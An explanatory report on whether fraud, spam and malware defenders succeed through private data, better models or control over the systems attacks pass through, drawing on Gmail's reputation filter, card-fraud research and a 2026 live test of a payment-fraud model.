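# Do defenders against fraud win through better data or better models?

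## How fraud, spam and malware are detected

Banks, email providers and antivirus companies use automatic detectors to find a small number of attacks in a very large amount of ordinary activity. Banks look for payments the cardholder did not make, email providers for unwanted or dangerous messages, and antivirus companies for programs written to do harm (malware). These defenders stop most attacks, but people disagree about why. Some credit the defenders' private records, and others the quality of their models. Still others note that defenders usually run the system an attack has to pass through, so they can block or slow the attack regardless of what the model predicts.

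The disagreement matters for forecasting the effects of AI because each explanation implies a different future. Developers now publish the parameters of capable models, and a fraudster can run and adapt these "open-weight" models as easily as a bank can. If defenders win because they have better models, their advantage should shrink as open-weight models spread. If they win because they have private data, their advantage could survive even when both sides run the same model. If they win because they have the power to block and delay, their advantage would depend mostly on institutions and would carry over badly to places where defenders lack that power.

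### A payment, an email and a download

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes the checks on a card payment in an online shop, based on the system of a payment company the researchers worked with. The card issuer's server first confirms that the card is active and that the balance and spending limit allow the purchase, which takes a few milliseconds. The payment must then pass blocking rules, which experts write by hand as short if-then statements that use only the facts of the request itself. The real rules are confidential, but the paper gives an invented example that denies any internet payment on an unsecured website. A payment that clears both stages goes through.

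Detection continues after the payment is completed. A payment request has few fields (observed attributes such as the amount, merchant or time), so the system adds the cardholder's average spending, the number of purchases that day and the place of the last one. More hand-written rules and a statistical model then score this fuller record. For example, a rule might assign 0.95 to a purchase made within an hour of another on a different continent. Investigators review the payments with the highest scores, telephone the cardholders, block the cards that thieves have used and record each case as genuine or fraudulent.

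Other companies apply the model earlier. Visa examines more than 500 attributes in about a millisecond while the payment is pending, then sends a risk score to the cardholder's bank, which approves the payment, declines it or follows up with the customer. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, works on the merchant's side. Its *Transaction risk prevention* describes a score from 0 to 99, and Stripe blocks payments at 75 or above by default.

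Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) report in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* that the real-time check has a limit of about a hundred milliseconds, and that operators tune it to avoid stopping genuine customers, so it misses much of the fraud. In the system they measured, only 1% of defrauded cards were out of use within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. More than 90% of the cards were used for at least one more transaction within the first day.

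Confirmation that a payment was fraudulent comes later still, usually through a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant after the customer disputes the charge. Card networks typically allow 120 days from the payment to open a dispute, according to Stripe's *How disputes work*, and the process can then take two or three months. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts the ordinary delay before a chargeback at nearly a month. It also notes that chargebacks are an imperfect record of fraud, because some cardholders never notice a fraud and others dispute a purchase for reasons unrelated to fraud. Payments that nobody disputes count as genuine by default. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that a model that depends on chargebacks misses the most recent fraud patterns because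 its labels arrive late.

Email is checked differently. Hearn (2014), in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, described Gmail's filter after about four and a half years on its abuse team. The filter works out which domain probably sent the message and looks up that domain's reputation, a number from 0 to 100. A reputation of 70 means that about 30% of the sender's mail looks like spam. Google computes similar scores for the links in the message and the internet address it came from, and a bad score on one spreads to the others. If a link with a bad reputation appears in mail from an unknown address, the address gets a bad reputation too, so a spammer who changes everything except one link still ends up with bad reputations for the rest. The message then goes to the inbox or the spam folder, or the server refuses it.

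Users label mail, often quickly, by pressing "report spam", and leaving a message alone counts as a vote in its favour. Hearn's team settled the old dispute over what counts as spam by defining it as "whatever our users say spam is". This is circular, but it yields a label for almost every message. The system has two weaknesses. First, it has to let through mail from senders without a reputation, because otherwise users could never label it, so spammers race to send as much as they can before their score drops. Google's first version took hours to update scores, and engineers had to replace it with one that recalculates continuously. Second, spammers opened Gmail accounts and marked their own mail as "not spam".

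The downloaded program comes from a real case, described in Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017). On the morning of 24 October 2017, someone in St Petersburg downloaded new ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment, disguised as an Adobe Flash update. Microsoft's antivirus software on the computer flagged the file as suspicious and queried the company's cloud service, where several models agreed, but not with enough confidence to block it. The service instructed the computer to lock the file, upload it and wait while other models examined it. Microsoft also "detonated" the file, which means running it in isolation to watch what it does. Fourteen minutes after the first encounter, a tenth customer, in Ukraine, downloaded the same file, and the service blocked it at once. From then on, the service needed only the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed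 from its contents. Microsoft later released a more specific detection that gave the malware its name.

In this case the defender learned the truth in minutes, compared with weeks or months for the payment. Microsoft chose the case, which dates from 2017, but it still documents the same sequence. The computer runs light checks first and sends file metadata to the cloud if they are inconclusive.

### What data access consists of

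Data access is whatever a defender can observe that others cannot. It has three parts, and the rest of the argument depends on keeping them separate.

Telemetry means records of activity that a defender collects from its own systems. A payment network's telemetry is largely account history, and Visa's *Risk Essentials* mentions profiles that go back up to two years. A mail provider records the addresses, domains and links in the messages it handles. Microsoft says its antivirus reports details of a suspicious file, including its name, size, partial hashes and entropy (a measure of how random the contents look).

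A defender's network position can let it observe the activity of many parties together. A small shop knows nothing about a first-time customer, but Stripe says there is a 92% chance that it has already seen the customer's card. Gmail can compare one sender's messages to many recipients. The clearest example in malware detection is Google's CAMP, which judged programs downloaded through the Chrome browser by reputation, without regard to their contents. Abu Rajab, Ballard and colleagues (2013) reported in *CAMP* that it served 200 million users and detected about five million malware downloads a month.

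No single party sees all the data relevant to detecting card fraud. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* points out that anyone who collects data below the level of the bank lacks the cardholder's complete history. The bank, however, knows little about what happens inside the shop. Stripe now lets a business add its own information, such as product catalogue data or a customer's loyalty status, to a custom fraud model.

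Detectors learn from labels, which are confirmed outcomes of past cases, such as a chargeback, a spam report or a verdict that a file is malicious. Labels are harder to obtain than they seem. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues observed that investigators label only the payments that the system has flagged, plus other recent payments on the same cards, so the newest labels come from a skewed sample. A blocked payment can never lead to a chargeback, so the defender does not find out whether the block was right. This is probably why Stripe alters the reported score on a small share of payments to measure how its models perform.

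Phua, Lee and colleagues (2010) found in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* that companies almost never released real fraud data, for legal and competitive reasons. They suggested that researchers study spam instead, because spam data was public.

### General capability and domain-trained skill

"Better models" can mean models with more general capability or models better trained for a domain, and much of the dispute depends on which people mean. General capability is what a model can do before anyone trains it on private data, such as writing code, reading a contract or imitating the tone of a bank's letters. Open-weight models tend to equalise this capability. A domain-trained model is trained on a defender's own records, and its skill depends as much on the data as on the design.

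In *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Stripe's head of data and AI, Emily Sands, discusses a domain-trained model that the company built from tens of billions of transactions. A rival could copy the architecture but would still lack the transactions.

Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, used a small conventional model to score payments and a language model to explain the scores. They trained the scoring model, which was built from decision trees, on 67,240 simulated payments, of which 598 were fraudulent. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model in general, to explain why a payment's score differed from those of similar payments. It picked properly contrasting payments for comparison in 16 of 900 runs when it chose its own method, and in all 900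 when the researchers gave it a fixed procedure and tools. The experiment did not test how well the language model could detect fraud. When the work is divided this way, greater general capability among defenders or fraudsters need not change the model that does the scoring.

Even within one company, it is hard to tell whether improvements come from better data or better models. Stripe's *How we built it* describes creating new features, meaning new fields computed from existing records, as one of the best ways to improve its models. Engineers study past attacks, notice a pattern, such as one in throwaway email addresses, and search the whole network for it. This could count as a better model because it adds no new data, but the search needed the network's records and the idea came from labelled attacks.

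### Hits, false alarms and the budget

Suppose 1,000 payments in a million are fraudulent. A detector has 90% recall (it catches 90% of the fraudulent payments) and a 1% false-positive rate (it wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones). It therefore catches 900 frauds and raises 9,990 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%.

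In general, if p is the share of cases that are fraudulent, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, false alarms make up most of the denominator. Perfect recall would raise the example's precision only to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Axelsson argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is also what limits systems that detect computer break-ins. The "accuracy" that some vendors and papers quote means little when p is tiny, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% of the million payments correctly.

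A defender also has an intervention budget, the fixed share of cases that it may block or review. With a budget of 0.5%, it can act on 5,000 payments in the million, but the detector above raises more than twice that many alarms, so the operator has to set a stricter threshold and give up some recall. A fair comparison between two detectors therefore measures how much fraud each one catches within the same budget. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue for a similar measure, the precision among the alerts that investigators have time to check, and add that investigators may start to ignore alerts if too many are false.

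When the budget is unknown, researchers often report average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall as a number from 0 to 1. Dou and Cao's tree model scored 0.63 on test data in which 0.66% of payments were fraudulent; random ranking would have scored about 0.007. Some of the remaining gap to 1 may be impossible for any model to close, because a fraudulent payment and a genuine one can look identical in the available fields. This limit is called the detection ceiling in this report.

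False alarms harm legitimate users. Hearn recalls a crude text rule at Gmail that threw away the mail of an Italian woman called Olivia Gradina, whose name contains "viagra" if the space is ignored. The harm varies by field. A message in the spam folder can still be found, and locking a file for a few seconds does little damage, but refusing a payment may lose the sale. Phua and colleagues note that a missed fraud usually costs more than a false alarm, but that both costs vary from case to case and over time.

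### What would count as a defender advantage

A defender has an advantage if it keeps losses low and stable, at acceptable cost, while attackers adapt. The advantage is a matter of degree, and a company may have it in one channel but not another.

Nguyen and colleagues cite €1.8 billion of fraud in 2018 on cards issued in Europe's common payments area, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much people spent on those cards. Attackers' costs matter too, and occasionally someone can observe them. Hearn used the prices in a Russian shop that sold webmail accounts in bulk. Gmail accounts cost about $25 per thousand when his team began work on sign-ups and roughly four times as much later, while Hotmail accounts sold for $10. He thought it would be hard to push the price much higher, because at that level spammers can profitably buy SIM cards and pass the phone check.

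A defender can always reduce fraud losses by making things harder for honest users. A bank that refused every payment would have no fraud. Vendors do publish figures on how their systems affect honest users. Stripe, for example, reports that one customer, Anthropic, saw an 83% fall in the number of legitimate payments wrongly blocked. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting number or the amount of fraud that got through before and after.

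Counts of blocked attacks are much easier to find but much less useful. Visa claims to prevent $28 billion of fraud a year, and Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Visa's figure is an estimate of how much fraud would otherwise have happened. Gmail's percentage depends on how much attackers send. If spammers send ten times as much mail and the filter still blocks 99.9% of it, ten times as much spam reaches inboxes. The percentage can also rise without any improvement in the filter if attackers send more spam from networks of hijacked computers, which by Hearn's account was the easiest kind to filter.

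Blocking an attack doesn't always stop the attacker. When Gmail's filters made the older techniques unprofitable, around 2010, some spammers began breaking into accounts and writing to the victims' contacts. In a spam filter's own statistics, this would have looked like a success.

There are three rival explanations for defenders' success. The private-data view is that defenders win because their telemetry, network position and labels reveal differences that an attacker can neither observe nor easily fake. The better-models view is that they win by extracting more from the evidence, so a sufficiently capable model could make up for thinner data, or an attacker's model could overcome richer data. The control view is that detection matters less than the power to delay a payment, demand proof of identity, charge for access or close an account, which works even when the detector is wrong.

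## The view that private data decides the contest

The case for private data is mostly historical. Defenders tried several ways of filtering, and the ones that lasted used records attackers could not see. Hearn makes the case most fully in a 2014 account of Gmail, which he wrote for a mailing list some months after leaving Google. He thought Gmail had won the spam war, "for now, at least", and the first lesson he drew was: "Large volumes of data is really important, of both legit and spam messages."

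### From word lists to sender scores

The earliest filters looked for patterns in the text of a message. Gmail kept such rules only as a last resort, because spammers can easily randomise their spelling and the rules do not work across languages.

Mail administrators then began sharing lists of the internet addresses that sent spam, and organisations such as Spamhaus formed to run them. Hearn thinks these blacklists worked better because using them "involved burning something that the spammer had to pay money to obtain". They also caused bitter arguments, since whoever ran a list decided whose mail got through, and many bulk mailers did not accept that they were spammers. Spammers got around the lists with botnets, networks of hijacked computers, often in people's homes. The list operators responded by mapping the address ranges of home connections, which do not need to send mail directly.

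In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006), Ramachandran and Feamster measured how well the lists worked. They registered a domain with no real users, so that everything sent to it was spam, and collected more than 10 million messages between August 2004 and the end of 2005. Their server checked each sender against eight blacklists as the message arrived. About 80% of the spam came from an address on at least one list, but the most aggressive list covered only about half of it. This roughly fits Hearn's account, in which shared lists were an improvement but still let a lot of spam through. The study could not measure how much legitimate mail the lists would have blocked, and they warn that the more aggressive lists were known for false alarms.

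When Gmail launched, it ran SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that combines checks on a message's content with blacklist lookups. Google quickly decided it was not good enough and built its own filter around the sender's reputation. The filter's architect described it in the conference paper *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006).

### How the score works

A reputation must be attached to an identity, and spammers can forge the "from" line, so Google relied on two authentication systems. SPF lets a domain's owner publish which computers may send its mail, and DomainKeys adds a cryptographic signature. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a reader's summary of Taylor's paper, reports that when a domain's owner had published nothing, Google guessed whether the sending computer belonged to the domain. These methods tied about 74% of legitimate mail to a domain, but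 only about 40% of spam.

Mail from a domain with a score below roughly 5 out of 100 went to the spam folder, mail from a domain above roughly 80 went to the inbox, and the rest went to a statistical filter. Most domains scored near one end or the other, so this simple rule could decide where much of the mail went. Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, quotes Taylor's example of eBay, whose score of 98.2 guaranteed its mail a place in the inbox. Buchheit, who created Gmail, was arguing that a sender with good habits should not have to pay for delivery.

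According to Hearn, the score is a moving average of manual feedback, meaning users' votes, and automatic feedback, meaning the filter's own verdict on each message, which counts for much less. The principle is easy to show with invented weights. Suppose that each piece of feedback moves the score part of the way towards 0 or 100:

new score = (1 − w) × old score + w × v

Here v is 0 for spam and 100 for wanted mail, and w is the weight of the feedback, say 0.2 for a user's vote and 0.02 for an automatic verdict. An unknown sender who starts at 50 falls below 5 after 11 spam reports from users, or after 114 spam verdicts from the filter. Because their votes weigh more, users can overrule the filter. If it has wrongly pushed a newsletter down to 5, seven "not spam" votes lift the newsletter back above 80.

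A bad score spreads from one field to another by the same arithmetic. For example, a spammer might sell pills through a web shop and run three campaigns.

| Campaign | Sending domain | Internet address | Link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | new | new | new | Reaches inboxes until users' reports sink all three scores |
| 2 | new | new | same as campaign 1 | Goes to spam on arrival |
| 3 | new | same as campaign 2 | new | Goes to spam on arrival |

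In the second campaign the spammer has changed the sending domain, the sending address and the wording, but the link still leads to the old shop. A filter that scored only senders would have to let this mail in, because it would have no record of the new domain. Gmail's filter also scores links, and because this one scores below 5, it sends the message to the spam folder. Each such decision counts as automatic feedback against the sending domain and address. After 114 messages both also score below 5, although no user has reported anything. For the third campaign the spammer buys a new web address for the shop but reuses the second campaign's computers, and their bad score lowers the new link's score.

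The spammer can only start afresh by replacing everything at once, every time, and Hearn says that those who slipped lost money.

### Why the records favour the defender

Hearn's account contains four mechanisms that would give an advantage to whoever holds the records.

A spam filter needs data on legitimate mail as much as data on spam. A link that appears in a thousand spam messages might belong to a pill shop or to a popular news site, and only legitimate mail shows which. Hearn says that a system that saw only spam could never correct its mistakes. Ramachandran and Feamster had the same problem because their domain received only spam. To learn which patterns were useful, they needed logs of about 700,000 legitimate messages from a provider with some 40 million mailboxes. The comparison showed that spam and legitimate mail came from much the same ranges of internet addresses, so blocking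 by range would often have been a mistake. However, the individual networks that sent the most spam were mostly different from those that sent the most legitimate mail.

A filter has to learn faster than the spammer adapts. If a spammer sends 1,000 messages a minute and the scores take three hours to update, 180,000 messages get through before the filter reacts. A three-minute delay lets through 3,000, and Hearn thought even three minutes was too slow. Speed depends partly on engineering and partly on the provider's size. If one recipient in 500 reports a message promptly, a provider needs about 5,500 deliveries to collect 11 reports. A provider with hundreds of millions of users will reach that number early in a large campaign, but a company with 200 employees may never reach it.

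Ramachandran and Feamster found that a single domain receives little of the spam being sent. They had a list of 117,268 computers infected with Bobax, a program that sends spam, and only 4,693 of them (4%) sent mail to their domain. Of those, 99% sent it fewer than 100 messages in 17 months. These computers were still more likely than the average spam source to be on a blacklist, probably because other domains had already received spam from them.

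Spammers also do not know which fields the filter uses. Some are obvious, such as the sending address and the links, but Hearn says that many others were secret and that the secrecy worked well. However, defenders sometimes have to choose between keeping the model hidden and collecting more labels. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen give an example from Google in *The War Against Spam*. The company wanted users to look through their spam folders and rescue legitimate mail, because this produces labels. Sorting the folder from most to least suspicious would have made the job easier, but spammers send test messages to their own accounts and could have used the order to learn how suspicious the filter found each message.

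Finally, every field the filter adds is one more thing for the spammer to change. If a spammer successfully renews each field 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, then every field is new in 86% of campaigns checked on three fields, 60% of those checked on ten, and 21% of those checked on 30. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because good software can change many fields as reliably as one. The calculation is more realistic when changing a field costs money, or when the spammer does not know that the field matters.

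### How spammers borrowed good reputations

The fight over links shows how these mechanisms worked and where they stopped working. Spammers can reword an offer endlessly, but customers must be able to reach the shop. When filters began to block known links, spammers broke the links up and asked readers to reassemble them. Too few did, and profits fell. Spammers then bought random domain names in bulk under cheap endings such as .cc, until the reputation of those entire endings collapsed and registrars began to crack down.

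After that, they stopped trying to look unknown and tried to look respectable. They put their pages on free blog hosts and hid their links behind URL shorteners, whose domains had good scores because many honest people used them. They also broke into ordinary websites, but this worked less well because most small sites appear too rarely in legitimate mail to have a strong reputation. Gmail became another good disguise, because Google had chosen to leave the sender's own IP address out of outgoing messages and was too large a sender for other providers to block.

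The most damaging form of borrowing was breaking into accounts. Hearn says that Gmail relied heavily on the rule that friends do not spam each other. The rule drew on an especially strong kind of private data, because a stranger cannot fake years of correspondence. When spammers took over large numbers of accounts, the rule "broke completely", and it became useful again only once accounts were more secure. A record of past behaviour helps the defender as long as the same person still controls the account, but more records of the same kind would not have helped much against stolen accounts.

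### Detecting spam without reading it

If data about senders is what matters, it should be possible to catch spam without looking at the text. One reason to expect this, according to Ramachandran and Feamster, is that a spammer can rewrite a message far more easily than move it to a different network. In their collection, 85% of the sending addresses sent fewer than ten messages each, so blocking single addresses achieved little. But 20 networks, each run by one operator such as an internet provider, accounted for 36% of the spam, and the pattern was stable over time.

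In 2009 Hao, Syed and colleagues, in *Detecting Spammers with SNARE*, turned this idea into a working detector. They used two weeks of logs from TrustedSource, a reputation service run by the security company McAfee. The logs came from a single server, which handled queries about some 25 million messages a day from 1.3 million addresses. SNARE used 13 fields, none of them drawn from the wording of a message, and five were available as soon as the sender's computer made contact:

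- the network the sender belonged to
- the distance between sender and recipient
- how crowded the neighbouring addresses were with other mail senders
- the time of day at the sender's location
- whether the sender's computer accepted the kinds of connection that a mail server normally accepts

Many of these fields separated spam from legitimate mail surprisingly well. About 90% of legitimate messages travelled 2,500 miles or less, compared with 28% of spam. Spam volume rose in the morning and fell late in the evening, probably because people were switching their infected computers on and off, while legitimate mail followed the working day.

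Hao and colleagues set the detector to catch 70% of spam, about what blacklists caught at the time, and compared the false-positive rates. In their data 95% of mail was spam, so a million messages would include 50,000 legitimate ones. The last column shows how many of those would be wrongly flagged at each rate.

| What the detector knew | False-positive rate | Legitimate messages wrongly flagged |
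|---|---|---|
| The sender's network only | 0.76% | 380 |
| First contact | 0.44% | 220 |
| One message, including its length and number of recipients | 0.29% | 145 |
| The above and 24 hours of the sender's history | 0.20% | 100 |
| All fields, but the address was absent from the training data | 5.2% | 2,600 |

This is better evidence for the data view than Hearn's history, because the learning algorithm stayed the same while the information changed. A day of history more than halved the false alarms compared with first contact. For addresses not seen in training, the false-positive rate was 26 times higher. Even the first-contact figure relied on other people's mail, because the system needed records of a new sender's neighbours to judge it.

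Old data also lost value quickly. When the researchers trained the detector once and tested it over the following ten days, it grew steadily less accurate, and they concluded that it needed retraining daily. A rival who stole the detector could therefore have used it for a few days, but would then have needed the logs to retrain it.

One limit of the study is that SNARE learned from McAfee's own scores, which came partly from heavier analysis of message contents, so it learned to imitate a system that did look inside the mail. The researchers also tested it only on messages that McAfee was sure about, which were probably the easier ones. The algorithm mattered too, since two standard alternatives, a support vector machine and a single decision tree, caught less spam and raised more false alarms on the same data. Hao and colleagues accept that a spammer could evade any one of the fields, but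 they claim that changing all of them at once would make a botnet less effective.

### The payments version

FICO, best known for American credit scores, makes a similar argument about card fraud. It sells Falcon, a system that scores payments for banks, and claims in *Fraud Detection* that "depth and breadth of data" affect a model's performance more than the "cleverness of the algorithm". It compares a fraud model to a doctor, who learns to diagnose by seeing thousands of patients.

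Falcon learns from a pool of payment records that its customers contribute, with personal details removed. FICO's *The Fraud Consortium* reports that more than 9,000 institutions contribute and that they account for two-thirds of the world's cards. It says the best predictor of card fraud is "other card transactions, and lots of them". The reason for pooling is that thieves rarely limit themselves to one bank. A bank that has never seen a particular trick can use a model that has already learned it from another bank's losses. FICO also warns members about new patterns.

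FICO has a commercial interest in this claim, because the pool is the part of its product that a competitor would find hardest to copy. Both posts are undated marketing, and FICO opens the consortium post by complaining about the "noise" from new companies that promote machine learning and new data sources. FICO says that its own research and independent work support the claim, but it cites no study and gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was or which algorithms it compared.

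FICO's own advice also fits the claim poorly. The post about data is the fourth in a series on five keys to fraud detection, and the other four are about modelling: combining different types of AI model, profiling customers' behaviour, separating specialised from generic analysis, and building systems that keep learning. Falcon also adds adaptive models, which learn from recent fraud, to the models trained on the pool.

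The pooled data could still explain why banks as a group do well against thieves, who cannot see it. It explains much less about differences between banks, since 9,000 institutions have access to what is learned from it.

### How much Hearn's history can prove

Hearn was in a good position to know what happened, but he is one witness describing his own team's work. He was also arguing that filtering would become extremely hard if providers could no longer read the mail, and a history in which data was decisive supports that argument. He gives no detection rates before and after each change. His main measure of success, the black-market price of Gmail accounts, reflects how well Google policed sign-ups and is weak evidence about reputation scores.

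His sequence of methods also changes too many things at once. Between the word rules and the reputation system, Google changed which fields it examined, how many messages it learned from and who did the engineering. Word rules might have failed because text is easy to alter, regardless of who holds the data. Shared blacklists are also some evidence against the data view, because they worked fairly well using information that anyone could look up.

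Gmail's replacement of SpamAssassin can support either view. Gmail received the same mail before and after, so the improvement came from new software. But that software was better largely because it used votes and sending records that Gmail already had at its launch and SpamAssassin had no way to use. SpamAssassin's developers had capable software but lacked this kind of data. One of them, Justin Mason, wrote in a comment under Buchheit's post that the project would love to use Google's reputation data if Google ever published it, and that the only public equivalents were the old blocklists.

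Taylor and colleagues show how much work it took to make the data usable. Many Gmail users never pressed the spam button. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam reported it, and the filter treated every unreported message as wanted, most examples of that spam would enter the training data labelled as legitimate. More data of that kind would make the filter worse. Google's engineers used rules of thumb to choose which messages to learn from, and methods that learn from a few labelled messages and many unlabelled ones.

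They also wrote their own learning algorithm, because the standard methods could not handle millions of messages and almost as many fields. It combined decision trees with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and ran on many computers at once. Few organisations could have built this in the 2000s, even with Gmail's records.

Hearn treats data, speed and the ability to police accounts as conditions for success, and never says that data alone was enough. Fast updates depended on a global system that could survive the loss of several data centres, which he considered an enormous engineering problem. Policing accounts kept spammers from spoiling the labels by voting for their own mail. His history is good evidence that Gmail could not have won without its data, but weak evidence that a defender with the same data and worse engineers would also have won.

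### Gmail's filters since then

Most of this evidence is old. The Gmail papers date from the mid-2000s, SNARE's logs from 2007 and Hearn's account from 2014, so they describe a time when botnets sent most spam and filters could detect little of a message's meaning.

Google's later descriptions include the same elements but give models a larger role. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* describes a detector for phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. The detector still drew on the reputation of links, and it held back under 0.05% of messages for closer analysis. In 2022 Kumaran described the method as "machine learning powered by user feedback". He named internet addresses, domains, authentication and users' votes as signals, all of which would have been familiar to Hearn.

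The biggest change came in 2024, when Google added a large language model it had trained on phishing, malware and spam. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, this model alone blocks 20% more spam than before. If Gmail was already blocking more than 99.9% of spam, as Kumaran had said, it could not have blocked 20% more of the same mail, so the figure probably refers to a narrower category or to a larger volume of spam.

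Google also says that the model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than the company could before. This only partly supports the data view. A defender with the same model but no users would have no reports to review. But Gmail had been collecting reports for years, and Google apparently could not examine most of them closely until it had a model that could read them.

By October 2026 Gmail was blocking 100 million phishing attempts a day, according to *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026). Laurie Richardson, who runs Google's Trust & Safety team, told Ramírez that AI is changing how quickly the company detects abuse and corrects its own systems. Speed was also one of Hearn's conditions, and here Google credits AI for it.

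Hearn's view that filtering had to happen centrally has held up less well. He thought phones were too weak to filter messages, but Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a Gemini model that runs on some of the latest Android phones and looks for scams in text messages. A model on a single phone presumably has to rely mostly on the conversation it is checking, without the millions of other messages that made Gmail's reputation scores possible.

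## The view that better models decide it

If private data decided the contest, a defender that changed its model but kept the same data should gain little. Several payment companies have published comparisons like this, and they report large gains. These gains are probably larger than usual, because a company has little reason to publish a new model that did no better than the old one. Most of the companies also tested on stored data and withheld the underlying numbers. But in 2026 Ant International, which handles payments for digital wallets, shopping platforms and merchants, ran a randomised test on live payments.

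### The Ant International test

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, compared a new model with two that the company already used. The older one, XGB-Online, uses boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and the company refits it periodically. The other is a neural network that follows SAINT, a published design for data in tables. From 8 June to 14 October 2026, the company randomly assigned payments to the three models in a test that covered 30% of the platform's transactions. All three models followed the same business policies and had an intervention budget of 0.5%, so none could do better simply by stopping more payments.

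During the first stage, which lasted until 2 August, the models scored card payments but blocked none, so their decisions could not hide any outcomes. The researchers waited for confirmed outcomes and measured how much of the fraud fell within the top 0.5% of each model's scores. From 3 August each model made real decisions, and the researchers compared chargeback rates, meaning the value of chargebacks divided by the value of successful payments.

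| Model | Recall, first stage | Chargeback rate against the trees, second stage | Overall loss rate against the trees, all tested businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 7.39% | – | – |
| Earlier neural network | 16.52% | 12.66% lower | 18.18% lower |
| New model | 29.79% | 28.28% lower | 37.88% lower |

Suppose 1,000 payments in a million are fraudulent and the budget allows 5,000 interventions. Choosing 5,000 payments at random would catch five frauds on average. At the recall rates in the table, the trees would catch 74, the earlier network 165 and the new model 298.

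The new model catches four times as much fraud as the trees but cuts chargebacks by only about a quarter, because most fraud still gets through. In the example, 926 frauds get past the trees and 702 get past the new model, 24% fewer. The measured fall in the chargeback rate was 28%, or 26% after the researchers adjusted for the mix of dates. For the earlier network, the same arithmetic gives a predicted fall of 10%, and the measured fall was 13%. This agreement is a good sign that the recall figures are real, since the two stages used different payments and one counted frauds while the other counted money.

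The headline figure of 37.88% is harder to interpret. It pools several of the company's payment businesses and subtracts money the company won back in disputes. The second stage covered only card payments on Antom, the company's platform for merchants. Han and colleagues do not explain why the pooled reduction is a third larger, or how they accounted for the eight weeks in which the models only scored Antom's payments. For card payments, 26% to 28% is the safer estimate.

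The researchers stopped collecting financial records on 25 October, 11 days after the last payments in the test, although customers can often dispute a payment for months. Late chargebacks will raise the rate in every arm, and they could change the gaps between arms if one model misses more of the fraud that takes longest to be reported.

The test is also weak evidence about how fraudsters would adapt to the new model. The company randomised by payment, so a fraudster stopped by one model could try again a minute later and be checked by another. Nobody had to beat the new model every time, so the four-month test cannot show what fraudsters would do if they had to.

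### How the model reads a payment

The new model has about 7 billion parameters, about 1.7 billion of which are active for any one task. It combines three kinds of input that fraud teams have often given to separate models.

The first is payment histories. For each new payment, the system retrieves three lists of earlier events, one each for the user, the card and the device. Each event includes its amount, its attributes and how long ago it happened. A separate network processes each list event by event and produces a numerical summary.

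A conventional system would reduce such a list to hand-built fields, such as the number of purchases in the past week. Emily Sands of Stripe explained on The Cognitive Revolution that if a fraud model counts activity over seven days, a fraudster who works this out can wait until the eighth day to attack. A model that reads the events themselves has no such fixed cutoff.

One payment history in Ant International's data shows how the order of events can be revealing. After a refusal, someone switched to another card but kept the same device and internet address. After a second refusal, the card and device both changed, but the internet address did not. The third attempt went through, two minutes after the first. That payment might not look suspicious on its own.

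The second input is the transaction fields, which include the attributes of the current payment and statistics that the business already calculates. The model learns which combinations matter. The last input is a map of relations between users, built from their transactions. The company computes this map in advance because the whole decision has to finish within 250 milliseconds. Fetching the histories takes 50 to 60 milliseconds of that, and the model takes about 47 on average.

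Much of the training uses no fraud labels. The company splits each customer's payment history into an older part and a newer part, then trains the network to pick the newer part that belongs with a given older part from among alternatives. If the alternatives are random, the network learns little beyond how often people pay, because a customer who makes three payments is easy to tell from one who makes 300. The company therefore uses only alternatives with a similar number of payments and similar amounts and timing.

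A companion paper, *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested how much this choice matters on a wallet business. After fine-tuning on the same tenth of the labels, recall was 5.64% with random alternatives and 24.62% with matched ones. This is some of the clearest evidence for the better-models view, because one decision about training more than quadrupled the fraud caught from the same records.

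### Which inputs mattered

To find out where the new model's skill came from, Han and colleagues removed one or two kinds of input at a time and retrained it on a stored sample of payments.

| Inputs | Average precision | Recall at a 0.5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Histories, fields and relations | 3.89% | 10.08% |
| Histories and fields | 2.94% | 5.53% |
| Histories and relations | 2.49% | 4.36% |
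| Histories only | 2.46% | 4.25% |
| Fields and relations | 1.06% | 1.79% |
| Fields only | 0.81% | 0.33% |
| Relations only | 0.65% | 0.72% |

Payment histories matter most. Without them, average precision falls by almost three quarters, and on their own they do better than the other two inputs together. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since the full model's recall varied by about three points between runs, but the drop without payment histories is much too large to be noise.

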